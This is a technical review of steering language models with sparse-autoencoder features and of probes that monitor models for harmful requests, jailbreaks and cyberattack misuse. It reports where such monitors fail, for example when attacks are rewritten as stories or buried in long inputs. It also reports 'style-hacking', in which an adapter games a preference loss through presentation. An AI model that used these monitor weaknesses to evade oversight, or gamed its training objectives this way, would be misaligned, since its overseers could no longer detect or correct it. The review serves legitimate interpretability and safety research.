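Backpropagation gives the rate at which $G$ changes with each steered strength. Multiplying this rate by −(1 − σ(0.8)), which is −0.31, gives the gradient of the loss. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 then subtracts a tenth of the gradient from each weight.

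| Feature | Original strength | Weight | Steered strength | Change in $G$ per unit of strength | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2 | −0.62 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.31 | −0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.22 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Feature D would help more than C, but its weight doesn't change. D's input to ReLU is exactly zero, where software treats the slope as zero, so D can only gain a weight from a token on which it is already active. In a batch with $d$ = −1, the steered strengths would be 1.6, 0.8, 0 and 0, because ReLU cuts C off at zero.

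At the first update, all weights are zero, so $G$ is zero and the multiplier is −0.5. For active features, the gradient is then proportional to the gradient attribution used to rank features, where the output is the preference between the two answers. YaPO in effect starts from that score and recomputes it as the weights grow.

The actual optimiser, AdamW, also divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so a feature that helps only a little, such as C, can gain weight almost as quickly as one that helps a lot.

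### How many features does YaPO use?

This loss does not penalise the number of nonzero weights. AdamW shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step, but this never makes a weight exactly zero. With the settings that Bounhar and colleagues list, the shrinkage adds up to at most about 1.5% over 600 steps. Features that never fire on the training texts keep a weight of zero, but any other feature can gain a nonzero weight.

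Bounhar and colleagues call YaPO's learned vectors sparse but do not report how many of the weights are nonzero. The number could be a hundred or tens of thousands. Their table of settings lists an "average index" of 68 for the smaller model and 98 for the larger one, but this is probably the average number of features the dictionary activates per token, which was fixed before YaPO trained anything.

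### YaPO against averaging

The main benchmark covers daily life in 15 countries and regions, and the answer options for each question come from places that share a language. For example, the options for a question about dessert after a family lunch include cookies and brownies (the US), fruit crumble with custard (the UK) and fruit platters (Australia). Bounhar and colleagues compared YaPO with three other methods: difference-of-means vectors, the same averaging applied to feature strengths, and BiPO, an earlier method that trains a dense vector with the same kind of loss. The table gives accuracy for Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice questions that name the country.

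| Language | No steering | Difference of means, activations | Difference of means, features | BiPO (trained, activations) | YaPO (trained, features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.4% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 56.2% |
| Spanish | 31.2% | 44.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 46.3% |
| Portuguese | 26.2% | 42.8% | 39.0% | 31.2% | 44.0% |
| Arabic | 21.7% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
| Hindi | 32.7% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 34.2% | 55.8% |

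YaPO had the highest average in every language, but outside Hindi and Arabic its lead over the better averaging method was about one point. An averaging method beat YaPO in five of the 15 places. Difference-of-means vectors did better in the US (70.7% against 59.8%), Brazil (44.0% against 41.6%) and Bolivia (44.0% against 42.1%). Averaged feature strengths did better in Spain (72.7% against 61.6%) and Mozambique (44.9% against 37.2%).

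The benchmark also includes versions of the questions that don't name the country, which allow a rough comparison between steering and prompting. In English, YaPO scored 44.1% on these, about the same as the unsteered model when the question named the country (43.4%). The two scores were also close in Spanish and Arabic, but YaPO scored much higher in Portuguese and Hindi.

The ranking changed when the model wrote its own answers. On questions that named the country, a language model judge gave BiPO the highest marks in English, Spanish and Portuguese, while YaPO led in Hindi and tied with BiPO in Arabic. In English, YaPO's answers scored 6.72 out of 10, slightly below the 6.91 without steering. Difference-of-means vectors scored far lower, with averages between 2.1 and 3.8. Averaging methods were also much more sensitive to the steering strength.

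YaPO was not the best method on other behaviours either. Difference-of-means vectors moved the model furthest, to an average of 1.90 on a four-point scale across hallucination, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests, compared with 1.76 for YaPO. When Bounhar and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B in Arabic, BiPO did best on multiple choice and averaged feature strengths did best on written answers. They tuned the steering strength only for the averaging methods on that model, so YaPO might do better with tuning. MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of the original model's for every method.

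### Choosing features afresh for each prompt

YaPO applies the same weights to every prompt. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead selects features separately for each prompt, using preference pairs but no gradients. It uses two dictionaries, one in an early layer to read the prompt and one in a late layer to edit the answer.

From 61,000 preference pairs, they compute a table that links each prompt feature $i$ to each answer feature $j$:

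$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\left[\rho_j(y_k^{+}) - \rho_j(y_k^{-})\right]$$

Here $g_i(x_k)$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires on an unusually large share of the prompt's tokens and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_j$ is the share of an answer's tokens on which feature $j$ fires. A negative entry means that feature $j$ fires more in the rejected answers to prompts where $g_i(x_k) = 1$.

For a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 features that fire on the most tokens, adds up their rows in the table, and selects the 16 answer features with the lowest totals. On each token of the answer, it reduces the active features among these 16 by a fifth of the strongest feature's activation, stopping at zero. For example, if the strongest feature is at 30, a selected feature at 10 drops to 4 and one at 4 drops to 0.

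The table compares the results on MT-Bench with those of DPO, a common way to fine-tune a model on preference pairs. MT-Bench uses a language model to judge conversations.

| Model | No steering | Fixed set of features | DSPA | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 3.49 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 4.33 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.12 | 3.24 | 4.86 | 5.52 |

DSPA did about as well as fine-tuning on the two Gemma models but much worse on Qwen. On AlpacaEval, another judged benchmark, it lowered the score of Gemma 2 9B from 21.1 to 20.0, while an instruction in the prompt raised it to 22.5. However, building the table for Qwen took about a fifteenth of the time DPO took, on one GPU instead of four.

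A fixed set of features gave poor results. DSPA may do better as much because it leaves inactive features alone as because it chooses features for each prompt. On the opening turns of MT-Bench, every feature it lowered in Gemma 2 9B came from the same pool of 50. FSRL, a 2025 method, trains a policy to set the feature strengths instead of looking them up in a table.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, run a gradient search for every prompt. They edit attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and train a small dictionary for each attention head. For each behaviour $k$, they average the feature strengths over examples to get a prototype $c_k$. The model first writes an ordinary answer, which the encoder turns into strengths $z$. The search then adjusts $z$ to raise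 the probability of the target behaviour $T$:

$$P_T = \frac{e^{-\|z - c_T\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|z - c_k\|^2}}, \qquad \nabla_z \log P_T = 2\left(c_T - \sum_k P_k\, c_k\right)$$

The gradient contains only the prototypes, weighted by the current probabilities. With two behaviours, every step therefore follows the difference between their means, and the search determines only how far to move. With more behaviours, it also determines how to mix the differences. This search is much more restricted than YaPO's, so its result is unlikely to differ greatly from a fixed vector.

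In one test, a model has to find a path through a grid with walls, and a program checks whether the path is valid and as safe as possible. A small Qwen model succeeded on 15.2% of grids with the full method, 14.8% with the same search on raw queries, and 14.2% with a fixed vector in the same dictionary. With about 3,000 test grids, differences this small could be due to chance. Difference-of-means vectors in the residual stream succeeded on only 4.2%, so where the model is edited seems to matter much more on this task than the search or the dictionary.

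### Auto Steer

Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, automates the whole process. The user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, optimises the features' strengths and returns a short list of edits.

A small independent test of the beta version in January 2025 used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with ten requests and 30 prompts for each. GPT-4o mini rated the requested behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5. Auto Steer reduced coherence by about 0.6 points, while adding the request to the prompt barely affected coherence and produced more of the requested behaviour. Combining the two methods produced the strongest behaviour but did not avoid the loss of coherence. In one case, using Auto Steer to make a model more creative turned its story about a magical forest into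 a string of phrases built around the word "ideas".

The same test included an automated version of hand-picking, in which a language model chose three features from ten search results and set their strengths. On the 70B model, this beat Auto Steer on both ratings. Goodfire has updated its software since then, so the results are weak evidence about the current version, but they show that an optimiser can choose worse features than a reader of labels.

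### Separating the optimiser from the dictionary

When a trained combination of features beats a difference-of-means vector, the gain could come from the training, the dictionary or both. The main comparison by He and colleagues changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. Their ablation keeps the data, the dictionary and the selected features fixed, but may not keep the steering strength fixed.

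Chalnev and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison for a single feature, because SAE-TS and the feature's own direction use the same dictionary and target. On the smaller model, the fitted SAE-TS vector scored 0.36 and the feature's own direction scored 0.13. However, the fitted vector also uses data from 50,000 measured interventions, which the feature's own direction does not. FGAA and SAE-TS use the same dictionary and fitted matrix, so the difference between them reflects the choice of target and the extra tuning.

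Two studies cover all four combinations of fixed or optimised vectors with raw activations or features. The first column of results below is the average over the five languages in the YaPO table. The second comes from Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, who steered a model to write feedback on code at one of six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. It shows the share of outputs that two judges placed at the intended level, which would be about 17% by chance.

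| Vector | Culture questions | Feedback at the intended level |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, raw activations | 43.5% | 16.6% |
| Fixed, features | 40.8% | 17.2% |
| Optimised, raw activations | 34.0% | 21.2% |
| Optimised, features | 45.4% | 26.3% |

In both studies, the dictionary clearly helps only with optimisation. On the culture questions, switching from raw activations to features lowers the score by 2.6 points with averaging and raises it by 11.4 with optimisation. On feedback, the switch raises the score by 0.6 points with averaging and 5.1 with optimisation. Optimisation on raw activations helps in one study and hurts in the other.

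The low score for optimised raw activations on the culture questions may be misleading. BiPO's training loss was still above 0.3 after 600 steps, while YaPO's fell below 0.1 within 150. Bounhar and colleagues attribute this difference to cleaner features. But on Gemma 2 2B, BiPO trains only 2,304 numbers while YaPO trains 65,000, and AdamW moves each one by a similar amount per step. If both methods used the single learning rate listed in the paper, YaPO could move the activation much further in the same number of steps. Training BiPO at a higher learning rate, or running YaPO on a dictionary of random directions, would test this explanation.

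The lead over the simplest baseline, an ordinary difference-of-means vector, is small in both studies. Optimised features beat it by 1.9 points on the culture questions. On feedback, the lead was 2.7 points over such a vector in the residual stream, which scored 23.6%. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also report a clear gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but they got it by optimising raw queries without a dictionary.

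## Hand-picked and fitted detectors for monitoring

In AxBench, using labelled examples to choose features greatly improved detection but not steering, so a dictionary is more likely to be useful for monitoring than for steering. But a linear probe on raw activations is a strong alternative for monitoring, because it takes little compute to train and is often very accurate.

### From one feature to thousands of weights

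The simplest detector is a threshold on one feature. It is easy to interpret, but it works only if the dictionary contains a feature for the target.

A small decision tree combines several features by checking whether each one fires. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), trained trees to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. A simplified two-level tree uses three features, which fire on text about dangerous pathogens and how to handle or spread them. Trees built on features did better than those built on raw activations, but both did worse than a weighted sum.

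Trees and other logical rules can express some conditions that a weighted sum can't. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two features fires. With a weighted sum, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ would each have to exceed the threshold, while $w_1 + w_2$ stayed below it. This is possible only if the threshold is negative, but then the alarm also sounds when neither feature fires.

In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) search for short rules of this kind automatically. They rank features by how much more often each fires on one class than on the other, then build candidate rules in three ways. The first converts a trained probe into logic gates with chip-design software and prunes the result, the second searches over formulas, and the third trains the gates with gradients. They then select the rule with the best validation accuracy.

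Over 24 tasks on Gemma 2 9B, the chosen rules used 3.8 features on average and were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a probe on all 16,000 features of layer 20. But the rules could use features from every layer and token, while the probe used only the last token. When Spanioli and David restricted five-gate rules from the formula search to the last token at layer 20, the rules scored 7.6 points below the probe. So a very short rule can do well, but mostly because it can use features from more layers and tokens.

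A probe limited to $k$ features fits a weight for each and excludes the rest of the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the 1, 20 or 100 features with the highest mutual information, and repeats the selection in every round of cross-validation so that the held-out examples can't influence it. A penalised probe starts from the whole dictionary, and the penalty determines how many features it keeps. A raw-activation probe uses the model's activations directly instead of the dictionary.

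### How an L1 penalty sets weights to zero

An L1 penalty adds the total size of the weights to the probe's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_j + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer on example $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose all the weights start at zero and half the examples are positive, so the probe gives every example a probability of 0.5. Moving $w_i$ slightly in the helpful direction lowers the first term at a rate of $|D_i|/4$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$, where $D_i$ is the feature's difference in mean strength between the two classes. The weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless $|D_i|$ is greater than $4\lambda$.

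With $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature needs a difference above 0.4 to get a nonzero weight. A feature that averages 1.0 on positive examples and 0.2 on negative ones qualifies, while one that averages 0.5 and 0.3 does not. Once some features have weights, another feature gets one only if it helps correct the remaining errors. A near-copy of a feature already in use adds little correction, so its weight often stays at zero even if its difference is large.

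An L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights instead. A square has zero slope at zero, so even a nearly useless feature gets a small nonzero weight. Researchers usually use L2 for raw activations, where they have no reason to single out particular numbers.

The calculation also shows that an L1 probe first selects the same features as a ranking by difference in means. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both ways of choosing $k$ features and found that the two methods generally gave similar results.

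### Turning many tokens into one score

A dictionary gives each token its own feature strengths, but an alarm usually applies to a whole text. *Pooling* combines a feature's strengths across tokens into one value. Suppose a feature has a strength of 6 on one token in the middle of a 100-token prompt and 0 on all the others. Using only the last token gives 0, averaging gives 0.06, and taking the maximum gives 6.

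Scoring a text by a feature's maximum activation over all tokens catches brief signals, but a single mistaken activation can also trigger an alarm. If a feature fires wrongly on one token in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts will contain at least one mistake. A threshold that works on short prompts may therefore raise far too many false alarms on long ones.

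Taking the maximum makes less sense for raw activations. It would take the first number from one token and the second from another, producing a vector that the model never computed. Attention pooling is a better option. It learns one vector, $q$, that decides how much each token counts, and another, $v$, that scores the tokens:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\, (v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

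If only one token in a text matters, $q$ can give that token nearly all the weight.

### Anthropic's biology classifiers

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues were among the first to report a feature probe outperforming a raw-activation probe, in work they call preliminary. They trained both kinds of probe on synthetic prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and tested them on several other datasets. The feature probes used an L1 penalty and the raw-activation probes an L2 penalty. The dictionaries' training data included extra biology text, which improved results on all but the human-written prompts.

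The largest reported gap was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The feature probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation probe. In one example, the raw-activation probe's classification of a question about recovering from pneumonia changed when the question was written in text-message spelling. The feature probe classified both versions as harmless.

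In the test on Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better than features on human-written prompts. With max pooling over tokens, features beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset, but reading only the last token worked better on the human-written prompts. The researchers suggest that max pooling may overfit to synthetic data because it gives the probe about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

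The feature probe's weights also revealed a problem with the training data. One feature with a large negative weight, which counted as evidence of harmlessness, fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, such as a word count or italic headers. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. Both the feature probe and the raw-activation probe had learned this pattern, which was real in the training data but has nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous.

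Other researchers have found similar flaws by reading features. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones very well. Only the harmless set contained questions, so they cleaned the data. This also helped the raw-activation probe, so their later comparison slightly understates the usefulness of features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dictionary isn't strictly necessary for finding spurious cues in a dataset. A feature for punctuation distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. The researchers also found this cue without a dictionary, by running an ordinary raw-activation probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to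 punctuation. Features still make the check easier, because they already have labels and top examples.

### Against stronger baselines

The biology note covers one subject, but Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence follows from another. Their main tests used Gemma 2 9B. The feature probes used 16 or 128 features, chosen by difference in means. The baselines were five standard methods applied to raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

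The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, this practitioner would choose a feature probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test AUC. Features also brought no meaningful average gain when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made positive examples as rare as 5%. When they mislabeled some examples, logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than a probe with 128 features.

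This seems to contradict the biology note, but pooling accounts for part of the difference. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, feature probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over tokens raised that share to 19.6% on a random subset of 60 datasets, but it fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the raw-activation probes attention pooling. They point out that the biology note had taken the maximum of each raw activation value, which is a weak baseline.

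Two more favourable studies have a similar weakness. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a dictionary of about half a million features. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, wrong answers to factual questions, and sentiment in about 10,000 film reviews.

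Probes on the 1,000 features with the largest difference in means, max-pooled across tokens, generally beat probes on the last token's raw activations. The exception was film reviews with little training data, probably because most of the signal is in the last token and max-pooling adds noise from the others. On harassment, ten features were nearly enough when training data was plentiful. Tillman and Mossing also tried max-pooling raw activations, which made the raw-activation probes worse, but they did not test attention pooling.

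In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed each feature's activations over all tokens, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a probe on these values for every feature in the dictionary. For toxic text in several languages, this probe had an F1 score of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for a probe on raw activations and 0.75–0.80 for one on a small set of features. The raw-activation probe read only the last token, so the full-dictionary probe's advantage over it could come from reading more tokens.

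Tillman and Mossing gathered information from a whole text in another way, by adding a question after it, such as whether the passage contains violence, and training a probe on the model's activation at the end of the question. This *prompted probing* was the best method when training examples were scarce, and it did about as well as the feature probes when there were many. It needs no dictionary, but the model has to process the added question every time. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested the idea on malicious requests and found that a 29-token question consistently improved detection on benchmarks not used to train the probe.

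### When the inputs change

A monitor will receive inputs unlike its training data, and researchers expected features to help most on these inputs. A probe on raw activations can rely on any faint pattern in its training examples, so limiting the probe to a few meaningful features should leave it fewer such patterns to use.

Smith and colleagues tested this on harmful intent. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on different datasets and on new jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous prompt. The raw-activation probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No single feature could fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but noticeably worse on the new data, the opposite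 of what they had predicted.

One reason is that the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, the probe's AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the drop on new data to 0.039.

They also question their original expectation. A misleading pattern, such as the presence of a question mark, can have a feature as clear as the one for violence, and a probe limited to a few features may then use the misleading one. Harmful intent may also depend on many concepts, in which case a few features could never capture it. Partly because of these results, the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

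Evidence from another test, translation, conflicts with the biology note. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it does not fire on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", does not indicate this limitation. Across eight datasets with altered inputs, raw-activation probes generally held up better than feature probes.

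Tillman and Mossing also found that feature probes trained on English passages did relatively badly on other languages. Gallifant and colleagues saw F1 scores fall by 15–20% when they trained on English and tested on Spanish, Russian or German. The success in the biology note may depend on its dictionary, which was trained with extra biology text, or on its subject. The subject is a possible explanation because Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary contained some features that worked across languages, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

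Raw-activation probes do not always transfer well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether Gemma 2 can answer a question from the information it has. They trained on 2,000 questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and half of the questions had no answer in their passage. On new SQuAD questions, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and a raw-activation probe about 90%.

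The ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Some features matched the raw-activation probe on a similar set of reading questions, and both did well on equations with a missing value. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. The raw-activation probe did badly on questions about whether the model knows a celebrity's age, while a few features did fairly well.

Heindrich and colleagues also found features at an earlier layer that worked well on the harder datasets, but a search on SQuAD did not rank these features highest. Combining more features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The dictionary therefore contained better detectors than the search could find, and the SQuAD data gave no way to identify them.

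*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why both approaches can fail. When a model stores more concepts than its activation has dimensions, a rule that is a weighted sum of the concepts may not be a weighted sum of the activation's values. A probe on raw activations can then work on the combinations of concepts in its training data but fail on new combinations. Recovering the concepts first would solve this, but SAEs do not recover them accurately enough.

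### Detectors in deployed systems

The best evidence for feature probes comes from Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that uses one to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the two companies built it. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message alongside the main model, and a classifier uses the small model's features to decide whether each token belongs to a name, address, phone number or email address. For privacy reasons, all the training data was synthetic.

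On real messages in English and Japanese, the feature probe found more personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes that Goodfire tuned extensively. Pooling can't explain this advantage, because the feature probe judges each token separately. But the advantage did not appear in a test on English-only data, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the feature probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it at finding at least half of each item.

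The feature probe's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% when Llama answered the same question in words. The probe was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than asking larger models that did about as well. Goodfire chose a random forest, which is harder to interpret than a short list of weights because it averages many decision trees.

Google instead uses raw-activation probes to detect misuse of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The hardest part was long inputs, which can run to about a million tokens and contain a single harmful request. The table shows error rates for four of their probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request.

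| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention pooling | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
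| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The simplest probe averages over the whole text, which dilutes the signal from a short attack, so it missed nearly all short attacks in long texts. Using the highest running average instead fixed this but raised many more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues selected the probe with ten-token windows for further tests because it kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Even the selected probe missed many attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

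Small false-alarm rates still matter at this scale. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then among a million short requests the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore pass uncertain cases to a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the estimates are quite uncertain.

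Detectors with few inputs take less compute to run. A probe over a whole dictionary has to run the full encoder, while a rule with four features needs only four of the encoder's rows. Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their short rules at once, and the model kept 97–98% of its normal speed. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes an even simpler detector for toxic text, which uses features that fire much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones. Users can trace each alarm to a feature, a layer and a token.

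### Why the best detector is rarely the best steering vector

A detector needs a feature whose correlation with the behaviour holds on new inputs, but the feature doesn't have to cause the behaviour. The formatting feature failed because its correlation with harmlessness was an artifact of the dataset, and the living-room feature failed because its correlation with the phrase held only in English. Steering needs a feature that has a causal effect on the output, which Guo and colleagues proved correlations alone can't establish.

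The best direction for monitoring can differ from the best direction for steering, even when the correlation is perfectly reliable. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, plus random noise, and the second number is only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise, so the best detector is (1, −1). But true and false statements differ on average only in the first number, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering with (1, −1) would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with truth.

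Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_r \propto (\Sigma + r I)^{-1} v$$

Here $v$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $r$ controls how much that variation counts. If the noise in the example has variance 1, a tiny $r$ gives nearly (1, −1), $r = 1$ gives (2, −1), and a very large $r$ gives nearly (1, 0).

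To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker set each one's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for detection were. A direction in between sometimes steered best. For sentiment, its steering effect was 27–56% stronger than that of the difference of means, but this gain shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for detection and steering.

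*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts linear probes to the directions in which a change most influences the model's later computation. The restricted probes detected concepts nearly as well as ordinary probes and steered much better, often about as well as a difference of means. The ordinary probes had therefore been relying partly on directions that predict a concept but have little effect on the output.

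Without such a restriction, acting on a good detector can fail to help or even do harm. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect when a model was about to state something false, but steering with them did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) mentions a critic with an AUC of 0.94 that could lower the success rate when researchers used its predictions to intervene.

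## Whether people can read an optimised combination

A weighted list of features looks more readable than a steering vector or a probe made of unnamed numbers, because every feature has a label. A combination is *legible* if a person can predict what it will do from its features and weights. Most of the weight must be on a manageable number of features, and their labels must be accurate and, taken together, enough to predict the behaviour. An interpretation is also more trustworthy if using another feature dictionary for the same model would lead to a similar interpretation.

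### The tail of small weights

A person faced with thousands of weights will read the largest and skip the rest. Whether that is safe depends on how the skipped directions overlap. If $N$ features have the same weight $w$ and an average cosine similarity of $c$, their sum has length

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{N} w\,d_i\right\| = w\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\,c}$$

Suppose an optimiser combines unit-length feature directions, giving one a weight of 5 and 10,000 others a weight of 0.01 each. If the 10,000 directions have an average cosine similarity of zero with one another, their weighted sum has a length of 1, which is small compared with 5. If their average similarity is 0.04, the sum has a length of about 20, four times the contribution of the most heavily weighted feature.

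SAE-SSV and YaPO each fit one list of weights and use it for every prompt. SAE-SSV keeps at most 128 features, but the published results for YaPO do not include a feature count.

### An adapter that chooses features on every token

*The Anatomy of Alignment* includes an unusually detailed attempt to read what an optimiser learned. Ferrao and colleagues trained their method, FSRL, on pairs of better and worse answers. They present it as a way to study what this kind of training rewards, and don't expect it to compete with fine-tuning.

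FSRL trains an adapter, a single layer that takes the activation $x$ and computes a change $v_i$ for every feature:

$$v_i = \mathrm{sign}(s_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(|s_i| - \tau_i), \qquad s_i = a_i \cdot x + b_i$$

Training sets $a_i$, $b_i$ and the threshold $\tau_i$. With a threshold of 0.2, an $s_i$ of 0.5 raises the feature by 0.3, −0.5 lowers it by 0.3, and 0.1 leaves it alone. FSRL then adds the changes to the feature strengths and decodes the result in the same way as YaPO. The loss is

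$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p'(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p'(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

plus an L1 penalty on the changes. Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens, $p'$ is the steered model's probability, $\beta$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 5. A model that gave both answers the same average log-probability per token would have a loss of 5.0.

The adapter reduced the loss from 6.99 to 2.58 on Gemma 2 2B and from 6.09 to 2.46 on the 9B model. The best fixed vector that Ferrao and colleagues tried on the 2B model only reduced it to 5.39, so changing the weights from token to token helped a lot with this objective.

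It also makes the combination harder to read. On an average token, the adapter changes about 95 of the 65,000 features in the 2B model's dictionary, and 58 of 16,000 for the 9B model. A person could read either list, but the list changes with each token. Over a whole dataset, the adapter uses a small group of features far more often than the many others it changes. On the 2B model, it selects and adjusts features using about 150 million learned numbers. People can read what the adapter did on a given text, but they can't tell from those numbers what it will do on a new one.

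### Style against honesty and safety

To summarise the lists, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort every feature by its label. Their alignment category covers concepts such as ethics, honesty, harm and refusal, and their style category covers formatting, punctuation and document structure. On the 2B model, the adapter increased the style share of active features from 19% to about 50% and reduced the alignment share from 23% to about 13%.

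They then switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time, without retraining it, and measured the loss again.

| Adapter's changes | Loss, Gemma 2 2B | Loss, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| All | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All except alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All except style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| All except both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

On the 2B model, removing the style features undid 58% of the improvement, and removing the alignment features undid about 1%. On the 9B model, the figures were 21% and 6%. More than half of the larger model's improvement remained after both categories were removed, so neither category describes most of what that adapter learned. Removing both categories from the 9B adapter together raised the loss by 1.64, more than the 0.96 total from removing each separately.

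Ferrao and colleagues call this result style-hacking, meaning that the adapter lowers the loss by changing presentation instead of substance. Because the categories differ in size, the researchers also divided each increase in loss by the number of features removed. Per feature, removing style features raised the loss 37 times as much as removing alignment features on the 2B model, and about 5.5 times as much on the 9B model. If every feature that the language model had misclassified contributed nothing, these ratios would fall to about 22 on the 2B model and between 3 and 4 on the 9B model.

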